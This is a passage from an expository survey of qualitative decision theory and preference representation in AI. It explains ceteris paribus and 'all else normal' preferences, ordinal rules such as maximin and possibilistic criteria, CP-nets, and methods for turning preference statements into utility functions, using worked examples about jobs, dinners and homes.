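The theorem allows some conflicts to stay unresolved. Thomason's logic leaves the hiker with two plans, and the goal-preference order leaves trade-offs between goals open. Of the five conditions, conflict resolution is the easiest to give up when someone can supply the missing preference later. But an agent that has to act alone can't always wait. Doyle and Wellman gave the example of a hungry donkey that prefers nearby food to distant food and apples to hay. If it refuses to choose between nearby hay and distant apples, it starves.

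Another solution is to record how strong each preference is. Doyle and Wellman noted that this requires comparing strengths both within each criterion and between criteria. The rankings then amount to numerical utilities, which an agent can add up. Tan and Pearl's degrees are a step in this direction. Doyle and Wellman doubted that designers would want to supply so many numbers, since avoiding them was one of the attractions of defaults.

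### All else equal and all else normal

Some remarks about preferences depend on what the speaker expects to happen. Suppose the walker would most like to drive when it rains, and wouldn't want an umbrella if she drove. Then the best rainy outcome has no umbrella, so by Boutilier's definition she doesn't prefer one if it rains. But she might well say, "If it's raining, I want my umbrella," because she usually can't get the car. Boutilier called this an expected preference. Its full condition is that it's raining and, as usual, she can't drive. A listener who knows she would rather drive can infer from her remark that the car isn't normally available.

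*Hidden Uncertainty in the Logical Representation of Desires* (Lang, van der Torre and Weydert, 2003) develops a logic of desire that addresses this dependence on expectations. The uncertainty is hidden because "I want my umbrella" mentions only the umbrella but also conveys an assumption about what rainy days are usually like for her.

Replacing "all else equal" with "all else normal" can reverse a preference. The job seeker prefers short hours at any given level of pay. But if long hours normally go with high pay and short hours with low pay, she prefers a normal job with long hours to a normal one with short hours. Jeffrey's averages gave the same result, but here we need to know only what is normal, not how probable it is.

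"All else equal" suits remarks about a feature that someone could change without changing much else. Examples are Hansson's preference for a round table, the job seeker's reply to an employer who offers her longer hours at the same pay, and an investor's preference for companies that respect the environment, if she means companies with similar returns. "All else normal" suits habits and rules of thumb, such as preferring red wine to white or not carrying an umbrella. It also suits requests to someone who chooses a whole package on the speaker's behalf, such as a travel agent who hears that a client likes small hotels. The client probably means the usual kind of small hotel, with its usual prices and no lift.

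One way to tell the two apart is to ask about an awkward case. If we ask the walker about rain, she will probably say she would of course take an umbrella, and she won't feel that she has taken back her original preference. If we ask the job seeker about badly paid jobs with short hours, she will say she meant short hours at the same pay.

A program that can't ask which reading is meant can make a different mistake in each case. If it reads the walker's general remark as "all else equal", her remark about rain contradicts it, which at least reveals the error. If it reads the job seeker's remark about short hours as "all else normal", no contradiction appears. The program concludes that she prefers a typical job with short hours to a typical job with long hours, and recommends the badly paid job.

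## Choosing under uncertainty without numbers

Even if we know exactly what the job seeker means by "I prefer short hours", we may not know which offer she should accept, because she can't be sure how a job will turn out. She still ranks the four kinds of job from best to worst: job 1 (high pay, short hours), job 2 (high pay, long hours), job 3 (low pay, short hours) and job 4 (low pay, long hours).

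Suppose a start-up will give her job 1 if it wins a contract and job 4 if it doesn't, while the local council offers her job 2 in either case. She generally prefers job 1 to job 2 and job 2 to job 4, but these preferences don't settle the choice, which also depends on how likely the contract is and how much worse job 4 would be than job 2. To apply expected utility theory, she would need numbers for both. Several researchers have tried to replace these numbers with rankings of outcomes from best to worst and of events from most to least likely.

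### Dominance

One act dominates another if its outcome is at least as good in every state and better in at least one. Few people would dispute this rule, but it often leaves two acts unranked. With three states and four possible jobs in each, there are 64 possible acts and 2,016 pairs of acts. If the job seeker has ranked all four jobs, dominance ranks 936 of these pairs, or 46 per cent. If she has stated only her two general preferences, and not how she ranks jobs 2 and 3, it ranks 665 pairs, or 33 per cent. With ten states, it ranks under 2 per cent of pairs, even if she has ranked all four jobs. Dominance probably helps even less in real decisions, because people seldom spend long on an option that another one beats in every state.

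Stochastic dominance uses probabilities but no utilities. One act stochastically dominates another if, for every outcome, it is at least as likely to produce something that good or better, and for some outcome it is more likely to. Suppose three states are equally likely. One offer leads to jobs 1, 2 and 4 in those states, and another to jobs 2, 4 and 3. Neither dominates the other state by state, since the first is better in the first two states and the second is better in the third. But the first offer has a higher chance of job 1 and of job 2 or better, and an equal chance of job 3 or better. Every utility function that respects her ranking therefore gives the first offer a higher expected utility.

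With three equally likely states, this method ranks 1,695 of the 2,016 pairs, 96 of them as ties. It cannot rank the start-up against the council unless the contract is certain or impossible, because the start-up offers the better chance of job 1 and the council offers the better chance of at least job 2.

In *Qualitative Models for Decision Under Uncertainty without the Commensurability Assumption*, Fargier and Perny (1999) suggested a version without numbers. For each kind of job, the job seeker only has to judge which offer is more likely to give her a job at least that good. The resulting ranking is transitive but still leaves some pairs of offers unranked.

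### Choosing the best worst case

The maximin rule, which the statistician Abraham Wald put forward in 1950, always gives an answer. It selects the act whose worst possible outcome is best. Under this rule, the job seeker should accept the council's offer, however likely the start-up is to win its contract.

Brafman and Tennenholtz (2000), in *An Axiomatic Treatment of Three Qualitative Decision Criteria*, asked what patterns of choice could come from this rule. Their agent knows which states are possible and nothing about how likely they are. They proved that, with a finite number of states, its choices fit maximin exactly when they satisfy two conditions:

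- **Closure under unions.** If the agent prefers action *a* to action *b* when the possible states are those in *U*, and also when they are those in *W*, it prefers *a* to *b* when any state in *U* or *W* is possible.
- **Closure under chains.** The agent's dislikes are transitive. Suppose someone prefers skiing in snow and walking in rain, and walks when it could do either. She must mind skiing in the rain more than walking in the snow. If similar choices show that she minds jogging in warm weather even more than skiing in the rain, she must also mind it more than walking in the snow.

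Closure under unions is plausible when *U* and *W* have no states in common, but less so when they overlap. Brafman and Tennenholtz described a man who likes only Swiss chocolate and finds an unmarked bar. He would eat it if he knew it was Swiss or French, and also if he knew it was Swiss or American. If his choices are closed under unions and he feels the same about every other country, he will eat the bar when it could come from any of six countries. Each extra country presumably makes it less likely that the bar is Swiss, but his choices can't reflect this. He acts as if leaving a Swiss bar uneaten were the worst possible outcome.

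Despite this, *On the Foundations of Qualitative Decision Theory* (1996), an earlier paper by the same authors, concluded with some reservations that maximin is a reasonable criterion. A variant of maximin in *Expected Qualitative Utility Maximization* gives probability a minor role. If two acts have the same worst outcome, the agent prefers the one that makes that outcome less likely.

Brafman and Tennenholtz also showed that the same patterns of choice fit two other rules, if we assign suitable values to the outcomes. Minimax regret minimises the largest possible difference between what the agent gets and the best it could have got in that state. The competitive ratio rule uses the largest possible ratio instead. So we can't tell from an agent's choices alone which of the three rules it follows. But applying either of these two rules requires numerical values, since a ranking has no differences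 or ratios.

Economists still use all three when they have no probabilities. *Procurement without Priors* (2025) prefers the competitive ratio for its procurement problem. It also describes a recent framework by Anunrojwong, Balseiro and Besbes that treats the three as special cases of one objective with an adjustable weight.

### Possibility theory

Maximin gives a far-fetched disaster as much influence as a likely one. Dubois and Prade (1995), in *Possibility Theory as a Basis for Qualitative Decision Theory*, proposed a more moderate rule that grades states by how possible they are. A state with possibility 1 would be no surprise at all, and a state with possibility 0 cannot happen. Several states can have possibility 1, so these grades are not probabilities and need not add up to 1. Outcomes also have values from 0 to 1. The pessimistic value of an act *f* is

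v⁻(*f*) = min over all states *s* of max(1 − π(*s*), *u*(*f*(*s*))),

where π(*s*) is the possibility of state *s* and *u*(*f*(*s*)) is the value of the outcome that *f* produces in it. The optimistic value is

v⁺(*f*) = max over all states *s* of min(π(*s*), *u*(*f*(*s*))).

An act has a high pessimistic value if it turns out badly only in surprising states, and a high optimistic value if it turns out well in at least one unsurprising state. When every state has possibility 1, the pessimistic rule is the same as maximin. The numbers only indicate order, and subtracting them from 1 reverses that order.

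Suppose the job seeker also has offers from a bank and a shop. She gives jobs 1 to 4 the values 1, 0.7, 0.4 and 0. The possibility of each state is in brackets.

| | Steady market (1) | Growing market (0.8) | Slump (0.7) | Pessimistic value | Optimistic value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank | job 1 | job 1 | job 4 | 0.3 | 1 |
| Shop | job 3 | job 3 | job 4 | 0.3 | 0.4 |

For the bank's pessimistic value, we take the larger of 0 and 1 in the steady market, of 0.2 and 1 in the growing market, and of 0.3 and 0 in the slump. The results are 1, 1 and 0.3, and the smallest, 0.3, is the bank's value. The same steps give 0.4, 0.4 and 0.3 for the shop, so the two offers tie. For the optimistic value, we take the smaller of the possibility and the utility in each state, and then the largest result. This step gives 1, 0.8 and 0 for the bank and 0.4, 0.4 and 0 for the shop, so their optimistic values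 are 1 and 0.4.

The pessimistic tie is hard to accept, because the bank's offer dominates the shop's. Both lead to job 4 in a slump, and that state alone determines both scores, so the bank's advantage in the other two states doesn't count. If a slump were more surprising, with a possibility of 0.4, the bank would score 0.6 and the shop 0.4. The optimistic rule can also ignore differences, since any offer that leads to job 1 in a steady market scores 1, whatever happens in a slump.

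*Decision-theoretic foundations of qualitative possibility theory* derives both rules from conditions on preferences among acts, much as Savage did for expected utility. Both belong to a larger family that Dubois, Prade and Sabbadin (1998) studied in *Qualitative Decision Theory with Sugeno Integrals*. The rules in this family replace the average in expected utility with a median. If an act has only two possible results, its value is the median of three quantities: the value of the good result, the value of the bad result and the agent's confidence that the good one will happen. For example, a driver may consider a route that will make him slightly late if the road is clear and very late if it is jammed. If he is confident enough that the road is clear, he values the route as if he were sure to be only slightly late. If he has no confidence that it is clear, he values the route as if he were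 sure to be very late.

The median rule can produce odd valuations. Dubois and colleagues imagined a lottery whose prize changes from a trip to the seaside to a less attractive trip to the mountains. To someone who maximises expected utility, the new ticket is worth less than both the old one and the mountain trip itself. Under the median rule, the new ticket is worth as much as the old one if winning is too implausible for the change of prize to matter. If winning is plausible enough, the ticket is worth as much as the mountain trip, although few people would pay as much for a decent chance of a holiday as for the holiday itself.

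### One scale for likelihood and value

Both possibilistic formulas compare 1 − π(*s*) or π(*s*) with the value of an outcome. This makes sense only if likelihood and value share a scale, an assumption known as commensurability. Fargier and Perny showed that the choice can depend on how we combine the two rankings. In their example, restated with the four jobs, offer A leads to job 1 in a state with possibility 1 and to job 4 in a state with possibility 0.5. Offer B leads to job 2 in the first state and job 3 in the second.

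| Values of jobs 1, 2, 3 and 4 | v⁻(A) | v⁻(B) | Better offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.3 | A |
| 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.7 | B |

The job seeker ranks the jobs and the states the same way in both rows. But in the top row every job has a value below 0.5, so the less likely state never determines the result. In the bottom row every job has a value above 0.5, so the rule becomes maximin.

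She therefore has to say where each job lies in relation to the possibilities. We could ask whether she would rather have job 3 for certain, or a bet that gives her the best possible outcome if the less likely state doesn't occur and the worst possible outcome if it does. This is easier than supplying exact utilities, but it still asks her to compare gambles, and many people who state general preferences would rather not do that.

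### The act that is more likely to do better

In 1997 Dubois, Fargier and Prade proposed a rule that needs no shared scale. For each of two acts, we find the set of states in which it is at least as good as the other, and we prefer the act whose set is more likely. Under this rule, the job seeker should accept the start-up's offer if the company is more likely than not to win its contract.

This rule is easy to explain, but it ignores how much better or worse the outcomes are. It would tell Boutilier's pedestrian to run across the freeway to save five minutes, because he will probably get across safely. It can also go round in a circle. Suppose the three states of the market are equally likely and the job seeker has these offers:

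| | Steady market | Growing market | Slump |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offer A | job 1 | job 2 | job 3 |
| Offer B | job 2 | job 3 | job 1 |
| Offer C | job 3 | job 1 | job 2 |

A is better than B in a steady or growing market, B is better than C in a steady market or a slump, and C is better than A in a growing market or a slump. Each has a two-in-three chance of beating the next, so she prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Yet all three offers give her the same one-in-three chance of each of jobs 1, 2 and 3. Majority voting among the walker's three criteria produced the same kind of cycle, with criteria in place of states.

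The cycle disappears if the states have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Then A beats B with probability 0.9, B beats C with probability 0.7, and A beats C with probability 0.6. But the steady market is then more likely than the other two states together, so whichever offer is better in a steady market always wins.

Fargier and Perny proved that any purely ordinal theory must have a drawback of this kind. By purely ordinal they meant that the preference between two acts depends only on which one does better in each state. They also assumed that the agent has a complete ranking of outcomes, which is the same in every state and has at least three distinct levels. Any rule that meets these conditions must be a version of the likely-dominance rule, though the ranking of events by likelihood may be incomplete.

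Requiring strict preference to be transitive then has a drastic effect. There must be a single group of states with two properties:

- An act that does better in every state in the group is better overall, whatever happens outside it.
- If one act does better in some state in the group and the other does better in another, neither is strictly better overall.

If no state is more likely than any other, the group contains all the states, and the rule is no more decisive than dominance. If the group contains a single state, the agent behaves as if that state were almost certain. If the agent's ranking of acts must also be complete and fully transitive, the states that matter must be strictly ranked by likelihood. The agent decides by the most likely state and considers the next only to break a tie. It can't regard two states as equally likely, as most people would for a coin toss.

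Fargier and Perny looked for ways to avoid this problem. Ruling out cycles without requiring transitivity still gives some state a veto. Applying the conditions only to acts that the agent could perform doesn't help if these still include every way of assigning three distinct outcomes to three relevant states. They found rules that compare both acts with an aspiration level more promising. For example, the job seeker might choose the offer that is most likely to give her at least job 2. This avoids cycles, but it treats job 1 as no better than job 2, and job 4 as no worse than job 3.

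This drawback matters less when some states are far more likely than others. An agent that plans only for what normally happens, like Boutilier's office robot, already ignores the unlikely states.

### Ranked goals and rough likelihoods

*Arguing for Decisions* (Bonet and Geffner, 1996) presents a procedure for simple, everyday decisions. The user lists the possible actions, rules about what they lead to, and goals in order of importance. She also labels relevant conditions, such as rain, as likely, plausible or unlikely. The procedure compares the actions on the most important goal and uses less important goals only to break ties.

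In one example from the literature, someone is deciding whether to go out for a newspaper and whether to take an umbrella. Getting the newspaper matters most, then staying dry, then not carrying an umbrella. Rain is plausible. In the table, +1 means the action will probably satisfy the goal, −1 that it probably won't, and 0 that it may or may not.

| | Get the newspaper | Stay dry | Avoid carrying an umbrella |
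|---|---|---|---|
| Go with an umbrella | +1 | +1 | −1 |
| Go without an umbrella | +1 | 0 | +1 |
| Stay at home | −1 | +1 | +1 |

The first goal rules out staying at home and the second rules out going without an umbrella, so the person should take the umbrella. If rain were unlikely, the 0 would become +1 and she should leave the umbrella at home. The program can justify its advice in terms she would recognise, namely that it might rain and she minds getting wet more than carrying an umbrella.

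Bonet and Geffner explained this method's assumptions in terms of expected utility. Each goal contributes separately to the total, a more important goal is worth vastly more than a less important one, and the agent can ignore anything unlikely. They also described a case in which these assumptions lead to a terrible decision. A patient will die without treatment, but the treatment has unpleasant side effects and is unlikely to work. An agent using the method ignores the unlikely cure, expects the patient to die either way, and chooses no treatment to avoid the side effects.

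A rough calculation shows the mistake. Suppose death has a utility of −1,000, the side effects −10, and the treatment works one time in twenty. Treatment then has an expected utility of 0.95 × −1,000 − 10 = −960, compared with −1,000 for doing nothing. Relabelling a cure as "plausible" would reverse the advice. Bonet and Geffner suggested using this sensitivity as a warning that someone should reconsider the decision. The program can detect when a small change in a label changes which goal determines the choice, but it can't resolve such a case.

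### What numbers still add

The choice between the start-up and the council shows what the ordinal rules leave out. Let *p* be the probability that the start-up wins its contract, and suppose 0 < *p* < 1.

| Rule | When to accept the start-up's offer |
|---|---|
| Dominance or stochastic dominance | no answer |
| Maximin | never |
| Likely dominance | when *p* is above 0.5 |
| Expected utility, with jobs worth 10, 6, 4 and 0 | when *p* is above 0.6 |
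| Expected utility, with jobs worth 10, 9, 1 and 0 | when *p* is above 0.9 |

As in the umbrella example, two people can rank the outcomes the same way but need different advice. In this case, they do whenever *p* is between 0.6 and 0.9. A rule that uses only the ranking must result in the same advice for both.

A rough answer is often enough. If *p* is 0.95, both people should accept the start-up's offer, and if it is 0.3, both should accept the council's. Likely dominance recommends the right act in each case, without either person having to work out an exact utility. An ordinal rule is safe when the act it recommends would be best under every set of probabilities and utilities the person might reasonably hold. Decisions about umbrellas and newspapers often meet this condition, and when they don't, a wrong choice usually does little harm.

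Numbers matter more when small risks accumulate. Dubois and colleagues intended the possibilistic rules for decisions that people make only once. A pedestrian with a one-in-10,000 chance of being hit each time he runs across a freeway might reasonably call an accident unlikely. If he crosses a thousand times, he has almost a one-in-ten chance of being hit at least once, but under a rule that ignores unlikely states, he would make the same choice each time.

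## From statements to rankings and utility functions

A restaurant's booking program can't act on a remark such as "I prefer fish to meat" until it can turn the customer's remarks into comparisons of specific dinners. One approach stores the preferences in a network and works with them directly. Another computes a utility function that agrees with all the stated preferences.

### Preferences as a network

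The network is a CP-net, or conditional preference network, which records preferences that depend on circumstances. *CP-nets*, by Craig Boutilier and four colleagues, describes how to build one from a person's answers. For each feature, she names the other features that could change her preference about it, called its parents. Then she says which value of the feature she prefers for every combination of its parents' values, all else being equal. These preferences go into a table attached to the feature, and an arrow runs to it from each parent.

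*Modeling Contrary-to-Duty with CP-nets* (2020) gives the common example of someone who prefers red wine with meat and white wine with fish. Suppose a diner choosing a main course and a wine has these preferences and also prefers fish to meat.

| Feature | Parents | Preference |
|---|---|---|
| Main course | none | fish over meat |
| Wine | main course | with fish, white over red; with meat, red over white |

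An improving change gives one feature a value she prefers, given the present values of its parents, and leaves everything else alone. Starting from meat with white wine, we can make three of them:

1. Change the wine to red, because she prefers red with meat.
2. Change the meat to fish, because she prefers fish to meat when the wine is the same.
3. Change the wine to white, because she prefers white with fish.

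Each change makes the dinner better, so by transitivity her three answers are enough to rank all four dinners from best to worst: fish with white, fish with red, meat with red, meat with white.

A network can be much shorter than the ranking it describes. A yes-or-no feature with *k* yes-or-no parents needs a table with 2 to the power of *k* rows. In another of the paper's examples, someone prefers a red shirt if her jacket and trousers are the same colour and a white shirt if they differ, so the shirt has two parents and its table has four rows. With twenty features and no more than two parents each, she would give at most 80 answers to describe her preferences over more than a million possible outcomes. But a single feature with ten parents would need 1,024 answers, so the method is practical only when most preferences depend on just a few other features.

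### Finding the best outcome

To find the best dinner, a program orders the features so that parents come before the features they affect. It goes through them once, assigning each the value the diner prefers given the choices already made. Here it picks fish, then white wine. If the kitchen has run out of fish, the program treats meat as fixed and picks red. The running time grows in proportion to the number of features.

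The sweep can start from any dinner that respects the fixed values, and it goes through the features one at a time. No step makes the dinner worse, and the sweep always ends at the same dinner, which must therefore be at least as good as all the others. The argument assumes that the diner is never indifferent between two values and that no feature depends on itself through a circle of arrows.

*CP-nets* also describes software that uses the sweep to display medical records. The example record has six items, including X-rays, physicians' notes and a CT scan. The program can hide the CT scan, show it in full or enlarge it in any of four places. A physician states preferences about how the items should appear, such as showing one item only when another is hidden. When a reader opens or closes an item, the program keeps the reader's most recent choices fixed and sweeps through the remaining items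 again.

The sweep can handle a fixed value, such as red wine, but not a limit on combinations. If dinner must cost less than £30, the diner may be able to afford the fish or the white wine but not both, and the sweep would still choose both. The program then has to compare the affordable dinners with each other.

### An order of importance that nobody stated

If the restaurant has only red wine left, the sweep recommends fish with red wine, although many people who share the diner's stated preferences would switch to meat.

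Fish with red goes against her preference about wine, and meat with red goes against her preference about the main course. The network ranks fish with red higher, which gives the main course priority over the wine, although she never said which mattered more. The paper describes this as somewhat surprising and notes that in these networks a parent's preference takes priority over its child's.

The priority comes from the "all else being equal" in her preference for fish, which means she must prefer fish whatever the wine. If she would rather have meat when the wine is red, the wine should be a parent of the main course. She may not notice this exception when asked about fish and meat in general. A program could check by asking her to compare fish with red wine to meat with red wine.

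The priority has limits when there are more features. The paper's next example is a diner who prefers meat to fish as a main course. He likes fish soup before meat and vegetable soup before fish, and he likes white wine with fish soup and red with vegetable soup. These preferences rank 27 of the 28 pairs of dinners. The exception is a pair with the same vegetable soup:

- meat with white wine, which goes against his preferences about soup and wine;
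- fish with red wine, which goes against only his preference about the main course.

So the main course outweighs the soup alone and the wine alone, but the network does not determine whether it outweighs both together.

Indifference causes a more awkward problem. Suppose someone doesn't mind whether she has fish or meat, but wants white wine with fish and red with meat. If she is indifferent between fish and meat with all else equal, then:

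- fish with white is better than fish with red;
- fish with red is exactly as good as meat with red;
- meat with red is better than meat with white;
- meat with white is exactly as good as fish with white.

The diner wants the wine to match the food and likes both matching dinners equally. These wishes are reasonable, but entering her indifference as "I don't mind whether it's fish or meat" would imply that fish with white is better than itself. *CP-nets* suggests either combining the main course and the wine into one feature or letting each depend on the other.

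### Preferences that depend on each other

If each feature depends on the other, the network contains a cycle. For example, the diner might prefer fish with white wine and meat with red, and also prefer white wine with fish and red with meat. This network is consistent and ranks both matching dinners above both mismatched ones. But it doesn't compare the matching dinners with each other, and the sweep can't start because neither feature can be set before the other.

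Other circles are contradictory. Suppose a couple fill in one network together. She wants the food to match the wine, and he wants the wine to clash with the food. Then fish with white is better than meat with white, meat with white is better than meat with red, meat with red is better than fish with red, and fish with red is better than fish with white.

Boutilier and his co-authors mostly set circles aside. They reported that networks without circles had worked well for web pages and medical records, and that they had trouble inventing sensible networks with circles, because a circle makes all its features equally important. They did mention web page layouts in which the best way to show each item depends on its neighbours. Their experience is useful evidence about what designers can work with, but customers may still have circular preferences that designers have trouble inventing.

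A test of whether people's preferences fit these networks would need to compare the results with how often random rankings fit. Two yes-or-no features give four outcomes, which a person can rank strictly in 24 ways. In 8 of these rankings, neither feature's preferred value depends on the other feature; in 8, exactly one does; and in 8, both do. Only the last 8 need a network with a circle. So if two-thirds of the people in a study had rankings that fitted a network without circles, the result would be no better than chance. If the study also allowed circles and any number of parents, no strict ranking could fail the test, because each would fit some network.

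### Comparing two given outcomes

The sweep finds the best outcome quickly, but comparing two given outcomes can be impractical. *Reasoning about soft constraints and conditional preferences* (2009) notes this contrast for networks without cycles. For networks with cycles, Goldsmith and colleagues proved that comparison is hard by translating planning problems into questions about CP-nets, so a fast method for comparing outcomes would also be a fast method for planning.

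Often a program needs only a ranking that respects the stated preferences, which is easier to find. *CP-nets* proves that every network without cycles is consistent, and the proof contains a quick way to rank all outcomes. To compare two outcomes, the program goes through their features, parents first, and stops at the first one on which they differ. The outcomes agree on that feature's parents, so its table determines which value is better, and the outcome with that value ranks higher. The resulting order respects every stated preference, and each comparison needs only one pass through the features.

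More than one order may respect the same preferences. Suppose a home buyer wants a garden and a nearby station, and neither preference depends on the other. A program that checks gardens first ranks a home with only a garden above one with only a station nearby, while a program that checks stations first reverses the ranking. A property website could safely use either order to sort its listings, but it shouldn't tell the buyer that she prefers the home at the top. The hard part is finding out whether every order that fits her statements ranks one home above the other.

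### Building a utility function

A table in a CP-net compares the values of a single feature, so it can't express a comparison between two features, such as "I'd rather have a garden than a station nearby". McGeachie's thesis *Utility Functions for Ceteris Paribus Preferences* (2002), which Doyle supervised, presents a method that handles both kinds of comparison. It takes any consistent set of ceteris paribus statements about a finite number of yes-or-no features and produces a utility function that agrees with them.

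The program draws a graph with a point for every possible outcome. Whenever a statement directly compares two outcomes, it draws an arrow from the better one to the worse one. If arrows for strict preferences form a loop, the statements contradict each other. If there is no loop, the program can read a number for each outcome off the graph, and McGeachie gave four ways to do so:

- **Longest path down:** count the outcomes on the longest path that starts at this one and follows the arrows.
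- **Descendants:** count all the outcomes that the arrows lead to from this one, including the outcome itself.
- **Distance from the top:** take the length of the longest path in the whole graph and subtract the greatest number of steps that lead down to this outcome.
- **Sorted list:** put all the outcomes in a single list, with better ones always before worse ones, and number them from the bottom.

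Suppose the home buyer strictly prefers having parking to not having it, a garden to a nearby station, and a station to parking. As we saw earlier, these preferences leave only one pair of homes unranked: a home with just a garden, and a home with a station and parking. The table shows the numbers for all eight homes. It omits the distance from the top, which here gives the same numbers as the longest path down.

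| Home | Longest path down | Descendants | One sorted list | Another sorted list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Garden, station, parking | 7 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Garden, station | 6 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Garden, parking | 5 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Garden | 4 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| Station, parking | 4 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Station | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Parking | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| None of them | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

All four columns give the same order for every pair that her statements settle. For the remaining pair, two columns give a tie, one ranks the garden higher, and one ranks the station and parking higher. Even the tie goes beyond her statements, because she never said she was indifferent.

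The methods disagree more when the buyer has said less. In one of McGeachie's examples, restated here with homes, the preferences put home 1 above home 2, home 3 above home 4, and home 4 above homes 5 and 6. Nothing has been said about home 7. These are the numbers for the three homes that have nothing ranked above them:

| | Home 1 | Home 3 | Home 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest path down | 2 | 3 | 1 |
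| Descendants | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| Distance from the top | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| A sorted list | 7 | 5 | 1 |

Home 3 is the best choice under either of the first two methods. All three homes are equally good when ranked by distance from the top, and home 1 comes first in this sorted list. Home 7 ranks joint last under the first two methods and joint first under the third because the methods rest on different assumptions about unmentioned outcomes. Boutilier disagreed with Tan and Pearl over much the same issue when he assumed that these outcomes were as good as possible.

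### The cost of the graph

With twenty yes-or-no features, the graph has more than a million points. A short list of statements can be enough to connect them all in a single line. Suppose the buyer states these three preferences, all else being equal:

- parking over no parking;
- a station without parking over parking without a station;
- a garden alone over a station and parking without a garden.

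They rank all eight homes from best to worst. McGeachie used preferences of this form to show that *n* statements can produce a path through all 2ⁿ outcomes. Twenty statements about twenty features could therefore force the program to follow a path through every point in the graph.

Independence between features can make the problem much smaller. McGeachie's method first assumes that every feature is independent of the rest, then looks for pairs of statements that contradict this. If someone prefers to carry an umbrella in the rain and to leave it at home in the sun, the umbrella and the weather have to go in the same group. The program builds a separate graph for each group, computes a score from each graph and adds the scores, with a weight for each group. Twenty features in five groups of four need five graphs with 16 points each, or 80 points in all.

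Statements that involve several groups limit the possible weights. For example, if the garden and the station are in separate groups, preferring a garden to a station means the garden must have the greater weight. The program collects these conditions as inequalities and searches for weights that satisfy them all.

Sometimes no such weights exist, even though the preferences make sense. Suppose a home can have no garden, a small one or a large one. Another buyer prefers a small garden without parking to parking without a garden. She also prefers a small garden with parking to a large garden without parking. Having some garden matters more to her than parking, but having a large garden instead of a small one matters less.

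The graph for gardens spaces the three sizes evenly, for instance at 0, 1 and 2. But she prefers a small garden to parking, and parking to a larger garden, so the first step in garden size must count for more than parking and the second for less. Scores of 0, 3 and 4 for the garden and 2 for parking would fit both preferences, but the method does not produce uneven steps. McGeachie solved this by putting the garden and parking in one group with a shared graph, which makes the calculation slower but can represent what she wants.

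### Trade-off statements

We can measure how informative each statement is by counting the rankings that still fit. Eight homes have 40,320 possible strict rankings. If the buyer says only that a garden, a station and parking are each an improvement, 48 remain. If she adds that she prefers a garden to a station and a station to parking, two remain, and they differ only in whether the home with just a garden ranks above the home with just a station and parking.

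The station and parking come out ahead in 44 of the original 48 rankings, but using that count to settle the last pair would be no better than counting goals, because we learn nothing new about the buyer from it.

A better way to close the gap is to ask how much more one thing matters than another. In *The Local Geometry of Multiattribute Tradeoff Preferences*, McGeachie (2007) gave a precise meaning to remarks such as "colour is five times as important as price", said of repainting a house. The remark constrains the partial derivatives of the utility function, the rates at which utility changes as one attribute changes and the others stay constant. Here, utility must rise five times as fast when the colour improves as when the price does.

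The meaning of "five times" depends on the units. An improvement of one pound in price is very different from an improvement of a thousand pounds, and colour has no natural unit. In another of McGeachie's examples, which is easier to use, a traveller thinks cutting an hour from a journey is worth an extra $50 on the ticket. If this rate is constant, a flight that is three hours shorter and costs $100 more is a good buy, because she values the time saved at $150.

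For yes-or-no features, we can compare how much value each one adds. Suppose a garden adds *g* to the value of a home, a station adds *s* and parking adds *p*, whatever else the home has. The buyer's earlier statements imply that *g* > *s* > *p* > 0. She should choose a home with only a garden over one with only a station and parking if *g* > *s* + *p*.

If she says that a garden is five times as important as parking, the choice still depends on *s*, the value of a station. With *p* = 1 and *g* = 5, she should choose the garden if *s* is 2, but the station and parking if *s* is 4.5. If she says instead that a garden is twice as important as a station, she should choose the garden. Parking is worth less to her than a station, so the two together are worth less than twice as much as a station. A program that can ask only one question should therefore ask how important the garden is relative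 to the station.

McGeachie intended these statements for people who work out what they want as they go along. His main example is Mike, who is using a program to shop for a laptop. Mike prefers a 3 GHz machine for $1,500 to a 3.4 GHz machine for $2,000, other things being equal. He later tells the program that weight is more important than price, and then compares two machines with different screens, weights and prices. By the end, the program has ordered the remaining laptops in a way that suits him.

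If the value he places on a laptop rises at a constant rate with speed and falls at a constant rate with price, his first comparison implies that an extra 0.4 GHz is worth less than $500 to him, or less than $1,250 per gigahertz. The program can then infer that he wouldn't pay $300 for an extra 0.2 GHz, because that is $1,500 per gigahertz.

A traditional decision analyst would begin by asking Mike which attributes matter, what their best and worst values are, which are independent of the others, and how he feels about various gambles. McGeachie wanted to be able to start with much less information. But he left open how to get people to reveal their preferences, which he called a hard and important problem. Mike is an invented customer, so the example illustrates how such a program could work but doesn't show that real shoppers would know what to tell it.

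### Does a utility function make the statements redundant?

McGeachie's method finds a utility function that represents any consistent set of ceteris paribus statements about a finite number of yes-or-no features. Someone who accepts the standard theory might therefore object that generic preferences add nothing to it.

But a function represents the statements only in that it never contradicts them. It also ranks pairs of outcomes that the statements leave open, and different functions rank those pairs differently. If a program keeps only one column of the home buyer's table and discards her statements, it can no longer distinguish the rankings that follow from her statements from those the method added.

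The gaps between the numbers matter even more when the outcome is uncertain, because the choice then depends on them, as in the umbrella example. Pigozzi, Tsoukiàs and Viappiani (2014) point out in *Preferences in Artificial Intelligence* that when we know only the order of someone's preferences, any numbers we assign to the options represent only that order.

Suppose she can either have a home with a garden and parking for certain, or wait for another home that has a 0.55 chance of offering all three features and will otherwise have only a station. If we use the longest path down as her utility function, waiting has an expected utility of 0.55 × 7 + 0.45 × 3 = 5.2, compared with 5 for the certain home. If we use the number of descendants, waiting has an expected utility of 0.55 × 8 + 0.45 × 3 = 5.75, compared with 6 for the certain home. The two functions rank the eight homes identically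 but lead to opposite choices here, and her statements give no reason to prefer either function.

The objector can improve the argument by replacing the single function with the set of all utility functions that fit the statements. One outcome then has higher utility than another under every function in the set exactly when the statements imply that it is better. Doyle and Thomason would have had little reason to disagree, since they proposed using generic preferences to constrain the choice of a utility function. On this view, generic preferences are compatible with the standard theory.

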